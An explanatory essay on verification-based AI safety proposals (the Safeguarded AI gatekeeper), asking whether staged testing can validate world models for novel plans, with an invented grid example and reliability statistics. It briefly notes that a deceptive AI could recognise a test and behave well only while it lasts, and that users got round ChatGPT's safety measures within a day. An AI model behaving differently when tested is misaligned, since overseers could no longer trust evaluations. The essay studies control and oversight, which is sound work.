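# Whether staged testing can validate world models for novel superhuman actions

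## What does a certified plan assume about the world?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a computer system meets a written requirement. Engineers have so far applied it mostly to small, critical pieces of software, because the work is slow and needs specialists. Some AI researchers want to extend it to the actions of advanced AI systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of such proposals. Under these proposals, a separate program must check a proof that an AI's plan is safe before the plan is carried out, however capable or opaque the AI is.

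Certified plans are appealing because ordinary testing is limited. Developers mostly test an AI by asking it questions, or by having skilled people try to provoke bad behaviour, so they find only the faults they happen to hit. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, yet users found ways round its safety measures within a day of its release. A proof can cover infinitely many cases at once, just as a theorem about all triangles removes the need to measure each one.

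A proof must be about mathematical objects, and a power station or a city is not one. The proposals therefore need a mathematical description of the relevant part of the world, and the proof holds for that description. Much of the dispute about the proposals is over what could justify trusting the description when a plan leads to conditions that nobody has observed.

### How the gatekeeper works

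The Safeguarded AI programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, set out to build a working version. ARIA (2024) used the word "gatekeeper" when it launched the programme. Here the word means the whole arrangement that allows an AI's plan to be carried out only after verification.

People first build a world model and a safety specification, probably with AI help. The world model is a mathematical description that predicts what would happen if someone took a given action. It may be a set of equations that engineers wrote by hand, a simulator that a machine learned from data, or something in between. The safety specification is a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) gives the example of an upper limit on the probability that an AI controller injures someone who would have stayed unharmed had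 the AI done nothing.

An AI then proposes a plan, which may be a single course of action or a controller that will make decisions for months. The world model predicts the plan's effects, usually as a range of possible outcomes with probabilities, and an AI searches for a proof that those effects stay within the specification. The verifier, a program that only checks proofs, then checks this one. If the proof is sound, the plan becomes a certified plan and may go ahead. Otherwise, the AI has to try again, or a simpler and more trusted controller takes over, though it does the job less well.

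A proof is easy to check, even though finding it may take enormous computing power. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code can do the checking. People can read that code, and they don't have to follow the proof, understand the plan, or trust the AI that produced both. This is why the scheme looks so promising for AI systems whose plans are beyond human judgement.

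They do have to trust everything the proof starts from. Dalrymple calls the mathematical models a "root of trust" for certification and concludes that teams of humans must audit them. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Nora Ammann expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and "surrounding assumptions" as machines do more of the proving. Ammann also judges timely international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely than it once seemed, and the programme has changed course and now mainly funds tools for modelling and proof. Cybersecurity is the first application, and energy grids remain among the later ones.

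### An invented example: a grid at 95%

Grids are a fair test of the idea. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, which defends the approach, describes them as a good fit because the science is solid and chaotic dynamics do not dominate. The following example and all its figures are invented.

A national grid operator asks an AI for a plan to run the country with 95% of its electricity coming from solar farms, wind farms and batteries. These sources connect to the grid through inverters, electronic devices that convert their output into alternating current synchronized with the grid. Coal, gas, nuclear and hydroelectric stations instead have heavy rotors that spin in time with the grid. When one station fails, the rotors at the others release some of their energy, which slows the fall in frequency and gives reserves time to respond. An inverter has no rotor, and its reaction in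 the first fraction of a second depends largely on its control software. Raising the share of solar, wind and batteries from 70% to 95% therefore changes what keeps the grid steady.

The AI proposes a controller that adjusts hundreds of thousands of inverters every second. The safety specification limits the probability of a nationwide blackout to one in 10,000 per year. The world model has equations for the power lines, the remaining power stations and the inverters, and its predictions were good when engineers compared them with recordings from days when inverters supplied up to 70% of the power. The verifier accepts the AI's proof that, according to the model, the controller stays within the limit when inverters supply 95% of the power, for all weather and demand within the ranges the model allows.

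The operator holds a flawless proof, and it still rests on several beliefs about the country outside the window:

- The grid's actual state on the first day is among the starting states that the proof covers.
- The model leaves out nothing that could bring about a blackout. Dalrymple and colleagues make this part of their definition: the world model should include every future effect that matters to the specification.
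- The inverters on people's roofs run the software that the model describes. Andrew Dickson, a critic whom *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes, asks how anyone would know that the machine in the proof is the machine in the room. The reply is cryptographic authentication and hardware that resists tampering, which may well settle what is running where.
- The equations hold at 95%.

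Authentication does nothing for the last of these, and neither do the recordings, which stop at 70%.

### Verification and validation

Engineers who rely on computer simulations have long distinguished verification from validation. According to *Verification, Validation and Uncertainty Quantification (VVUQ)*, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), verification determines whether a computational model fits its mathematical description, and validation determines whether the model accurately represents the real application. The gatekeeper's verifier does something similar to verification, since it checks whether a plan meets the specification according to the model, but it does not validate the model. If someone entered a false value for an inverter's response time into the model, the verifier would still accept a correct proof based on that value.

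NASA's standard for models and simulations (2024) defines validation in terms of a model's accuracy for its intended uses, so nobody can validate a model once and for all. The standard also defines a "domain of validation", here called the tested range, as the region of inputs for which the model's results compare well with a reference such as real measurements. ASME's *Introduction to VVUQ* (2025), a teaching module, draws the tested range as a patch on a chart, with the intended uses as another patch that may or may not lie inside it. Predictions interpolate between known results inside the tested range and extrapolate outside it. The module gives the example of a traffic model meant for rush hour, which should be tested against rush-hour data rather than data from a quiet Sunday morning.

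The 95% plan extrapolates in the share of inverters, and it might also extrapolate in demand, weather, the mix of manufacturers or the location of the batteries. Even a plan for 65% could fall outside the tested range if it combined these in a way that the recordings never captured. The model's output does not show when this happens, because the grid equations yield a blackout probability for 95% in the same form and to the same number of decimal places as for 60%. NASA notes that engineers can run a simulation beyond its domain of validation as long as the inputs stay within limits that the software can handle.

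Suppose the proof establishes that the probability of a blackout, calculated in the model, is at most ε, and let δ be the most by which the real probability could exceed the model's. The real probability is then at most ε + δ. The verifier confirms only ε, which in the example is one in 10,000. If the model's error at 95% could be as large as one in 100, the operator can count only on the real probability being at most about one in 99. A stronger proof would barely help, because even reducing ε to zero would leave a bound of one in 100. Evidence about δ has to come from outside the proof.

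In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues consider a world model that is wrong with a probability of at most p at each step. If a proof shows that a plan satisfies the specification for n steps, they say people should expect it to do so in reality with a probability of at least (1 − p)^n. The grid controller acts every second, or 86,400 times a day. With p at one in a million, the formula gives only about 92% for a single day. To match the specification's one in 10,000 over a whole year, p would have to be around three in a trillion. This calculation is pessimistic because it treats every error as a disaster, and most would be harmless. The footnote also takes p as given ("we have reason to believe"), but the operator doesn't know p at 95%.

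Pure mathematics has no such gap, because its theorems are about mathematical objects and don't have to match the physical world. Lean, a formal language for mathematics, lets a computer check every step of a proof, whether a person or an AI model wrote it. Someone should still read the formal statement to make sure it expresses the intended theorem, but after that the computer's check is enough to establish the theorem.

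A proof about a physical plan always relies on the world matching the proof's assumptions. Dickson's example is the Perseverance lander, which NASA sent to Mars. The guarantee was only that the onboard software would run as its designers intended. Nobody had proved anything about the landing, or even that a faulty transistor would not stop the software. The gatekeeper is more ambitious, since its world model is supposed to include the physics as well. Including the physics could make it possible to prove claims about the landing, but the proof would then assume that the model's physics is correct, including any mistakes in it.

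Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used tool for testing Python programs, thinks that having to assume the world model is accurate defeats much of the purpose of certifying a plan. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says the world-model approach has not solved the problem but "just moved it around a bit", because somebody still has to convince him that the model matches reality. He would rather people worked directly on figuring out what could go wrong and why.

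*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* concedes that the guarantees are about a model and that no model is perfect, but argues that a model can be vague and still be right. For example, a prediction that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be true even if nobody knows the exact figure. A vague model is considerably easier to justify, but the operator would still need grounds for thinking that the true behaviour at 95% lies within the stated range.

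Dalrymple and colleagues add that every strategy for safe AI depends on beliefs about the world, and that using a world model at least means writing them down. That seems correct, and it is an advantage because an auditor can find the inverter equation and ask where it came from. They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, then sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This may show that a good enough model of the grid could exist, but it doesn't help the operator tell whether the model they have is good enough.

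### Actions that are both superhuman and novel

For plans inside the tested range, a careful engineer can be fairly comfortable with these assumptions, because existing recordings would reveal a bad model. Novel superhuman actions are harder, and they combine two separate features. An action is superhuman if people could not have found it, or could not have assessed it, without an AI's help. It is novel if it leads to conditions absent from all the data and tests behind the world model.

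An action can be superhuman or novel without being both. Suppose that the AI's controller ran the grid on an ordinary weekday with 60% of supply from inverters, and kept every flow and voltage within familiar values. The action is superhuman because no engineer could work through its millions of settings, but the recordings cover the conditions, so it is not novel. Suppose instead that a manager orders every gas-fired power station off on a windy afternoon. That is not superhuman, since anyone could have thought of it and any grid engineer could explain why it is a bad idea, but it is novel if the grid has never run that way.

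An action's novelty depends on the conditions it leads to and on what data the model has about them. A plan that nobody has tried may lead to ordinary conditions. Running at 95% might be routine for a country whose grid has done so for years, but its records would help the operator in the example only if the two grids were similar in the relevant ways.

People can normally catch a faulty world model before it does damage by comparing its predictions with data or by having an expert review the plan chosen with it. Under novel conditions there are no data to compare, and the expert's review is worth much less if the plan is superhuman. That leaves the audit Dalrymple asks for, in which people examine the model instead of the plan. An engineer who could never assess the controller might still notice that the equations omit how neighbouring inverters react to one another. But someone would have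 to know, before the grid has ever run at 95%, that these reactions matter at that level.

Designers also can't treat such conditions as rare. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that many machine-learning methods tend to give wrong answers with high confidence in novel situations, and that using powerful AI will probably create such situations. They advise assuming that distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which people tested a model and those in which they use it, will occur. It is certain to occur in the grid example, because the operator asked for the plan in order to put the grid into a state it has never been in.

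## How would staged testing build trust in a world model?

Staged testing checks a world model in steps of increasing scale and consequence, and the results of each step determine whether the next may go ahead. The grid operator therefore doesn't have to jump from 70% to 95% on the strength of a proof. The model first has to predict something small and harmless, then something harder, so its mistakes should appear while they can still do little damage. Aircraft makers similarly use wind tunnels and test flights before a new design carries passengers.

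Proponents of guaranteed safe AI have described parts of such a sequence, but apparently none of them has proposed the whole. Dalrymple comes closest in the 2024 thesis, which covers evaluation suites, simulation and deployment but has no laboratory experiment or small trial in between. Those two steps come from ordinary engineering practice. For the 95% grid, with invented thresholds, the full sequence might look like this:

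| Step | What engineers compare | What counts as a pass | What a pass permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back data | Predictions for 50 past power-station failures with recordings that the modellers never saw | Frequency stayed within the predicted range all 50 times | Planning with the model in simulation |
| Simulation | The AI's controller with the present one, in the world model and in a separate, more detailed simulator | The simulators agree closely, and the new controller does better in both | Laboratory tests |
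| Sandbox experiment | Predictions with the behaviour of 40 real inverters, cut off from the grid | The inverters respond within the predicted range to every fault | A trial with real customers |
| Small physical trial | Predictions with measurements on an island that runs at 95% for three months | No measurement leaves the predicted range, even when engineers disconnect a generator on purpose | Going slightly above 70% on the national grid |
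| Limited deployment | Predictions with live measurements at 75%, on mild days, with the old controller on standby | Three months within the predicted range | 80%, and rougher weather |
| Wider deployment | The same, at 80%, 85% and 90% | The same, at each level | The next level, and finally 95% |

### How each step adds to the evidence

The first step works only if the modellers have never seen the 50 recordings. People can tune a model with enough adjustable parameters to fit almost any set of past events, so a good fit to the data they used is weak evidence. Unseen events are a better test because the model could have got them wrong. In his thesis, Dalrymple asks the teams working on applications to start collecting datasets early and to design ways to evaluate predictive models, which is roughly the closest the thesis comes to describing this step.

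Whether a model passes a test also depends on the form of its predictions. Dalrymple wants world models to express both ordinary probabilities and "Knightian" uncertainty, where nobody can defend any particular probability. Such a model is in effect a set of models, and a proof has to hold for all of them. Its predictions are therefore ranges, and it passes a test if the real outcome falls inside the range. A model could pass every test by giving extremely wide ranges, but then the verifier could never certify a useful plan, because at least one model in the set would predict a blackout.

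In simulation, the AI's controller competes with existing ones. The thesis aimed for a learned controller with proven safety bounds that would beat uncertified controllers in both everyday performance and handling adverse events. It also sought applications with problems of five sizes: almost trivial, solvable by analysis, routine for existing methods, at the edge of what is practical, and large enough to be a "game-changer". Engineers can check results against trusted answers at the smaller sizes but not at the largest, where they most want the AI's help. Testing larger problems shows whether the method can handle more parts, but it cannot reveal a wrong inverter equation, because the simulator uses that equation at every size. The separate simulator in the table could reveal the error, unless its builders copied the equation from the same source.

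In the laboratory, engineers can first check the model's predictions against real inverters. They can cut the power or feed the inverters a badly distorted signal, which they would never do to a city. The island adds real weather, equipment from many manufacturers and sudden rises in demand, such as when customers all boil their kettles at half-time. But its grid is smaller than a country's, so an effect that needs long power lines or very large numbers of inverters may not appear there.

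When the national grid goes above 70%, the first move is five percentage points instead of 25. Each level that passes joins the tested range, so 85% is an extrapolation from 80%. Under the thesis, groups of stakeholders make a go/no-go decision on every new deployment, informed by the proven bounds. The thesis also includes a backup controller and a runtime monitor, which compares incoming data with the model. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (Kolly and Segerie, 2023), which explains Dalrymple's earlier plan, adds controllers that run for a fixed time, perhaps a week, so that people can start again if they dislike the outcome.

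A failed step is also useful. If the frequency on the island leaves its predicted range, engineers can look for the missing effect, correct the equations and return to the first step. If they used the old recordings to make the correction, they would need new ones to test the corrected model.

The sequence of tests is most convincing where problems build gradually. If neighbouring inverters disturbed one another slightly at 75% and a little more at 80%, the measurements would drift towards the edge of the predicted range well before a blackout. There would be no such warning if the grid ran perfectly up to 88% and then collapsed.

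### Would a bad model show itself before deployment?

The hope that errors will show in time goes back to a post from 2022, written under Dalrymple's online name. davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, proposed to keep three jobs apart: learning a world model, planning with it, and acting. The plan was far more ambitious than running a grid. It was meant to get humanity through the period in which advanced AI could cause a global catastrophe, and it relied on four hypotheses:

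- People can build a world model that is accurate enough for this purpose and that a group of humans fully understands.
- People can specify features of the future that, if kept within limits, make an existential catastrophe unlikely.
- AI can help to find the necessary proofs soon enough to matter.
- Developers can train AI systems to pursue their goals for a limited time only.

davidad considered all four plausible and claimed that if any of them failed, the failure would be detectable before deployment. The result would be "a flop rather than a catastrophe".

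This seems right for some kinds of failure. If the proofs are too hard to find, the verifier has nothing to accept and the plan is not carried out. If nobody can write a world model that others understand, the reviewers will notice. The difficult case is a model that everyone understands but that leaves out an effect. The reviewers would recognise every equation and see nothing wrong until the missing effect interfered with the plan.

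The post does include a way to look for omissions, since davidad would tune some AI systems to search for sequences of events that the world model allows but that would greatly surprise a human. For example, a grid engineer would question a simulation in which half the inverters dropped out and the frequency barely moved. Human reviewers would also approve changes to the model, and stakeholders would receive reports on the proposed plan before deciding whether to deploy it. These checks are good for catching something that an expert knows and the modellers forgot, but they are weaker at 95%, where the engineer may be no better than the model at predicting what will happen.

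The confidence is easier to understand because the plan was supposed to need little new science. Someone replying under the post expected the modelling to be "mostly consolidating science that's already understood", with superhuman ingenuity going into engineering. If novel conditions only recombine known effects, a thorough model can cover them, and a careful reviewer could find anything it overlooks. But if large arrangements of familiar parts behave in ways that nobody has worked out from the parts, someone has to build one and observe it. A grid at 95% falls between these cases, since engineers know the physics of each device much better than they know how hundreds of thousands of them will interact. davidad once shared the critics' view that no formal model can prove anything about the real world, but later came round to the computer scientist Stuart Russell's position that good enough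 models are plausible.

Kolly and Segerie, whose text Dalrymple proofread, define the first hypothesis more strictly, requiring a simulation precise enough that verifying an AI's behaviour inside it ensures proper behaviour in the real world. They add a step between proof and deployment in which people examine the AI with other safety methods, such as studying its internal workings and trying to provoke bad behaviour. This step may expose a bad controller, but it would not expose a false model. They also concede that using a set of models helps with known gaps in knowledge but does not solve "unknown unknowns", the facts nobody has thought to consider.

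Their explanation includes a roadmap, partly written by Dalrymple, that was to begin in 2023 with a toy model of the video game *Super Mario* and then apply the same methods to electricity grids. Industry projects, formal commitments from AI laboratories and an international consortium by 2029 would follow. Some of the conditions for moving to the next stage are technical, such as successfully training a language model to help with proofs, and others concern winning support. None requires comparing a world model's predictions with new measurements. The roadmap is a plan for developing the method and finding backers, so staged testing of the model would have to be added.

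### Building the model through everyday use

*Gaia Network*, a proposal from December 2023, objects that the Open Agency plan leaves too large a gap between building the world model and acting on it. It proposes many small models instead, each attached to a particular thing in the world, such as a farm. Each model would observe that thing, predict what will happen to it and recommend what to do, so its predictions would be constantly tested against reality "with as little delay as it could possibly get". Several models of the same thing could compete, and users would choose the one that predicted best. The designers would check the network's truthfulness as it grew and argue for greater reliance on it as evidence accumulated. *Gaia Network* makes the track record the main reason for trust, much more plainly than Dalrymple's thesis does.

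The company Digital Gaia also developed a prototype called Fangorn in the first half of 2023, with partners that included a conservation organisation running farming projects in Colombia. Each Fangorn model covered a plot of land. It combined the projects' own reports with public satellite data, estimated the land's condition, predicted its future state and shared what it had learned with models of other plots. In the discussion under the proposal, one of the designers describes a pilot as a success because its users keep asking for a finished product, which is better evidence of demand than of accuracy. The designer also acknowledges that the team had not fully implemented or validated the trust and payment mechanisms that the network would need at a larger scale.

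*Gaia Network* offers what it calls a heuristic argument that the network would converge on the truth. Each model updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence, so further observations should eventually correct any error that matters in practice. A footnote gives an important exception, which is that a model that assigns a possibility zero probability can never learn that it is true, however much evidence arrives. Modellers often do this by accident when they choose too simple a structure. For example, if a grid model has no term for how neighbouring inverters react to one another, new data would not add one, and updating would instead adjust the model's other numbers to compensate.

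Everyday use also produces evidence mainly about everyday conditions. For example, farmers who plant familiar crops generate plenty of data on those crops. The designers expect the remaining uncertainty to give scientists a reason to run experiments, which would help. A poor choice of crop on one plot does limited harm, but there is no equally safe way to find out what happens to a national grid at 95%.

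### Testing the model instead of the AI

All of this fits poorly with the proponents' doubts about testing. TNW (2024), a technology news site, quoted Dalrymple as saying that the methods of big AI companies "rely on finite samples" and guarantee nothing about behaviour at deployment. Dalrymple and colleagues, who consider testing alone insufficient, give the example of an autonomous car that drives a million miles without a test driver having to intervene. They accept that its failure rate is then probably below one in a million miles, but only under the same operating conditions. If human drivers got used to such cars and drove more aggressively around them, the result might no longer apply.

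The same objection applies to the world model. Fifty recordings, 40 inverters and three months on an island are all finite samples. If a clean record at 70% can't guarantee how an AI will behave at 95%, it can't guarantee how the grid will behave either.

Proponents have a reasonable answer, although it doesn't remove the problem. A world model of the kind Dalrymple wants consists of parts that people can read and test separately, whereas a neural network is opaque and people often have to test it as a whole. Once an equation for one inverter is confirmed in the laboratory, it can be used in many plans and many countries, so evidence about it accumulates in a way that test results for a single AI system do not. Dalrymple and colleagues also worry that a deceptive AI could recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts, which power lines cannot do.

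They want a safety case with quantified guarantees, which can rest on experiments, theory or both. They use bridges as a historical example. About 25% of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theoretical understanding later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. A later edition of Dalrymple's thesis relaxed the standard of proof to accept some estimates that are sure to be correct only as computation grows without limit.

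So the position is consistent, but it relies heavily on theory. Tests would confirm the parts of the model, and theory would extend the results to untested conditions. Bridge engineers could rely on theory partly because they had thousands of bridges to check it against, including some that collapsed. The operator has no grids at 95% to check against, and confirming every inverter equation in the laboratory would not show how the inverters behave together.

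### How much physical evidence is on the way?

Safeguarded AI was the most likely source of such evidence. ARIA backed it with £59 million and originally planned to fund two to four full teams, each in a different application area. Dalrymple hoped that at least one organisation would run a verified AI system in production. Even a success would have come from a fairly easy case, because the thesis prioritised applications with well-understood science, good measurements and little sensitivity to starting conditions.

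The plan changed in November 2025. In the ARIA interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the programme stopped selecting a team for its machine-learning area shortly before applications closed. General-purpose AI models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon provide many of the needed abilities. The programme moved the £18 million earmarked for this work to its tools for modelling and proof.

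ARIA later dropped the planned second phase of applications in cyber-physical systems, such as grids, where software controls physical equipment. The programme was meant to show that developers could offer powerful AI through a gatekeeper instead of an open chat interface. ARIA said that rapid progress had disproved the assumption that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. Dalrymple became a technical adviser and Ammann took over as director. A call for cybersecurity projects was open until 1 July 2026, with one track for building and verifying critical components and another for attacking them.

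Projects from the first phase are continuing to their planned end, and ARIA has considered extending a few. The original thesis described this phase as part-time work in which teams would find out what users need and draft models by hand, which corresponds to the first row or two of the table. One team interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes they described, and is now working with industrial partners to build and test products. Ammann leaves open whether ARIA will make another call for applications in 2027, and the programme is due to finish at the end of that year. It is unlikely to take a physical world model through the later steps of the sequence before then.

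Cybersecurity will produce evidence much sooner. Dalrymple gives the faster feedback in information technology as one reason for the change. In a project run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. This shows that proofs about software can hold up in practice. But the proofs mainly concern programs that people designed, and testers can copy those programs and attack them as often as they like, which an operator can't do with the national grid.

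Ammann suggests that verification of scientific models, such as those of climate or epidemics, may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. A consistency check can show that a model is wrong somewhere, but not that it is correct.

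## What do passed tests prove about a plan never tried?

A clean test record is weaker evidence than it looks, even for a plan within the tested range. Statisticians can calculate how weak if the tests are independent of one another and resemble the conditions of use. The tests don't resemble the conditions of a novel plan, so passing them may prove nothing about it.

### Inside the tested range

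Let p be the probability that the world model's prediction fails in any one test, for example because the measured frequency falls outside the predicted range. The model passes one test with probability 1 − p and n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. A long run of passes is unlikely if p is large, so statisticians conventionally reject any value of p that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. The borderline value satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the borderline value is p ≈ 3/n.

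By the rule of three, statisticians can be 95% confident after n clean tests that the failure rate is at most 3/n. After the grid operator's 50 clean recordings, the model's predictions might still be wrong for up to 6% of power-station failures. If all 40 inverters in the laboratory behave as predicted, up to about 7% of the inverters in the country could still behave differently.

The 95% means that a model with a failure rate above 3/n would have failed at least one test in 95% of such test series. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) contrasts this classical confidence, which measures how likely the tests are to expose an unreliable system, with Bayesian confidence, which is the probability that the failure rate is below some figure. The Bayesian calculation requires an initial opinion about the failure rate. If that opinion treats all rates as equally likely,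 the two calculations give almost the same number.

Most plans have many steps, and the chance of an error grows with each one. If p is now the error rate per step, the formula from Dalrymple and colleagues gives a confidence of at least (1 − p)^m in a plan proved safe for m steps. With an error rate of one in 1,000, this lower bound falls to 0.999^1000, or about 37%, over 1,000 steps. Keeping it at 99% requires an error rate of about one in 100,000. By the rule of three, the operator would need 3 ÷ 0.00001, or 300,000, test steps without an error to show that the rate is this low.

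Longer plans also need about 300 clean test steps per step of the plan for 99% confidence. A controller that acts every second for a year would therefore need 300 years of clean tests. The grid's specification is stricter. It limits the probability of a blackout to one in 10,000 per year, which would take about 30,000 years of clean tests. Counting only blackouts and ignoring the many harmless errors wouldn't shorten the wait, because by the rule of three, it also takes 30,000 blackout-free years to be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than one in 10,000 per year. If a thousand similar grids existed, they could share the testing and finish in 30 years.

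The tests also have to be independent, which can be hard to arrange. Instruments on the trial island might take a reading every second, or 7.8 million readings in three months. If those readings were independent, the rule of three would put the error rate below one in 2.6 million. But readings a second apart share the same weather, demand and inverters. If conditions on the island change only from day to day, the trial amounts to about 90 tests, and the bound is about 3%. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, treat independence as an approximation at best, since successive decisions by a vehicle's software may be linked.

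When an assessor doubts that tests are independent, passing more of them can eventually lower confidence in the software. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) gives an example. Reliable software would produce a very long run of passed tests, but so would tests that merely repeat one another, and repetition can become the better explanation as the run grows. In another example, the assessor of a nuclear reactor's protection system thinks the software might have no faults at all. Further passed tests then never reduce confidence, although confidence levels off short of certainty.

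### Lessons from aircraft and cars

Engineers who work on critical software ran into these limits decades ago. A common requirement for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini asked whether testing could show that software meets a standard like this. They assumed a constant failure rate and an observer with no prior opinion of the software. After t₀ hours without a failure, this observer should give a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) to another t hours without one. So 1,000 hours without a failure support only even odds on the next 1,000. For even odds on a billion hours, the software would have to run for a billion hours without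 a failure, or about 114,000 years. By the same formula, three months without a failure on the island would justify only a 20% probability of getting through the following year without one.

Correcting mistakes found during testing improves these odds less than one might hope. Littlewood and Strigini present data from the testing of a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was about 22 times the expected time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was about 70 times. Testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, and the remaining ones may be extremely rare. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A correction can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to rule this out except another long run without failures. So if the operator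 corrects the grid equations after a surprise on the island, the earlier tests become weaker evidence.

A method's past success also provides only modest support. Suppose the same modelling team has produced good models of ten other grids. Under the formula that Littlewood and Strigini apply to software methods, someone with no prior opinion who sees n successes in n attempts should expect a success rate of (n + 1)/(n + 2). For ten successes in ten attempts, that rate is 11/12, or about 92%, assuming the eleventh grid resembles the others.

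In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock did a similar calculation of how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a news article about their work, gives the best-known result: 275 million miles without a death would show, with 95% confidence, a rate of at most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The rule of three gives the same figure, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is 275 million. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to drive that far. Some of their other comparisons would need hundreds of billions of miles, and Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence.

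All these calculations are optimistic in assuming that nothing changes between the tests and later use. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post on a mailing list for safety engineers, accepts that this assumption is normally wrong but defends the calculations because a claim that fails even under the best possible conditions is certainly too optimistic. The post also objects that all vehicle developers take many precautions, so it makes little sense to treat them as if they knew nothing before the first mile.

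### Adding earlier evidence

That objection suggests a way around the enormous numbers. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) combines a clean record with whatever confidence engineers had beforehand. The method is meant to guide the roll-out of a new type of system, with little exposure at first and more as safe operation accumulates.

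A short calculation shows how prior confidence and testing combine. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that a system has no dangerous faults. If it does have one, let x be the probability that it would still have passed all the tests so far. The probability that a faulty system also survives a future r times as long as the past is then x^(1 + r) in total, counted from the start of testing. Given the clean record, the chance of a safe future is

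(0.9 + 0.1 × x^(1 + r)) / (0.9 + 0.1 × x).

Nobody knows x, so a cautious assessor chooses the value that gives the lowest chance. Researchers call this conservative Bayesian inference. For a future as long as the past (r = 1), the worst x is about 0.49 and the chance is still 97%. For a future five times as long, the worst x is about 0.7 and the chance is 94%. Both are far better than the even odds that Littlewood and Strigini found for an observer with no prior opinion.

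However, the engineers had most of this confidence before the tests. They began at 90%, and a clean record raised this to 94% for the longer future. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, warn that such prior assessments can be badly wrong and mention the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant, both of which had been through thorough safety processes. The grid operator would need an independent reason to be 90% sure that the equations have no serious error at 95%.

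These calculations also assume independent demands, a constant probability of failure and unchanged conditions of use. Those assumptions are reasonable when a company puts more copies of the same car on similar roads. They don't fit when an operator raises the share of inverters from 70% to 75%, because each stage changes the conditions as well as the amount of exposure. The method can justify running for longer at 70%, but applying it to 75% requires a further argument.

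### Outside the tested range

Suppose the world model is always right except in one unusual combination of conditions, such as very high inverter output, low demand and a recent fault on a long power line, where it is always wrong. The operator runs 30,000 tests, drawn from conditions in which this combination occurs once in 100,000. The probability that none of the tests includes it is (1 − 0.00001)^30,000, or about 74%, so the operator will probably see no errors. If so, the rule of three gives an error rate of at most one in 10,000. That bound is correct, since the real rate under test conditions is one in 100,000.

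Now suppose the AI's plan spends 20% of its steps in that combination, so the model is wrong on one step in five. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting through 20 of them without an error is about 1%.

The statistics were correct, but only for the mixture of conditions in the tests. For a plan with a different mixture, divide the share of time the plan spends in each condition by the share the tests spent there, and let W be the largest of these ratios. The plan's error rate can be up to W times the error rate in the tests. Here W is 20% divided by 0.001%, or 20,000. Multiplying the bound of one in 10,000 by 20,000 gives 2, which is useless as a bound because no probability can exceed 1. To show an error rate of one in 100,000 for this plan, the operator would need about six billion tests drawn in the same way. If the plan enters a condition that the tests never covered, W is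 infinite, and no number of such tests is enough. At 95%, the controller would spend nearly all of its time in such conditions.

Choosing tests more cleverly can reduce W. Engineers commonly test rare and dangerous situations far more often than they occur, then correct for this in the calculation. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise expect stronger bounds from adversarial testing and from simulations with randomised conditions. If the operator knew about the dangerous combination, a few hundred tests of it would expose the error, and the first probably would. But someone has to identify the combination and be able to create it. An AI that searches for the best plan may also reach such conditions far more often than would happen by chance.

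*CUBICS* (2026), a method for assessing machine-learning components in autonomous vehicles, estimates a separate failure probability for each kind of situation instead of one overall rate. A situation with no tests has no estimate, so assessors can see the gaps. This approach requires detailed records. Salako and Muhammad found that records without enough detail about past failures can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use them cautiously. If the grid's log recorded only whether each prediction was correct, and not the conditions, assessors could not tell from it what the 30,000 tests had missed.

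Evidence from one setting can count towards another, but it counts for less. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives a numerical example in which an autonomous vehicle moves to a new operating domain, and 1,000 clean scenarios from the old domain can replace about 120 in the new one. With 200 clean scenarios in the new domain, adding the 1,000 older ones raises the assessor's confidence from 84% to 90%. The calculation uses 90% confidence that the vehicle is at least as safe in the new domain as in the old, because difficult scenarios make up 9% of the total there, compared with 14% before. The operator has no such reason for confidence, since a grid at 95% has fewer heavy rotors to slow a fall in frequency and is probably the harder setting. The operator would have to overcome that difficulty to justify carrying the old evidence over.

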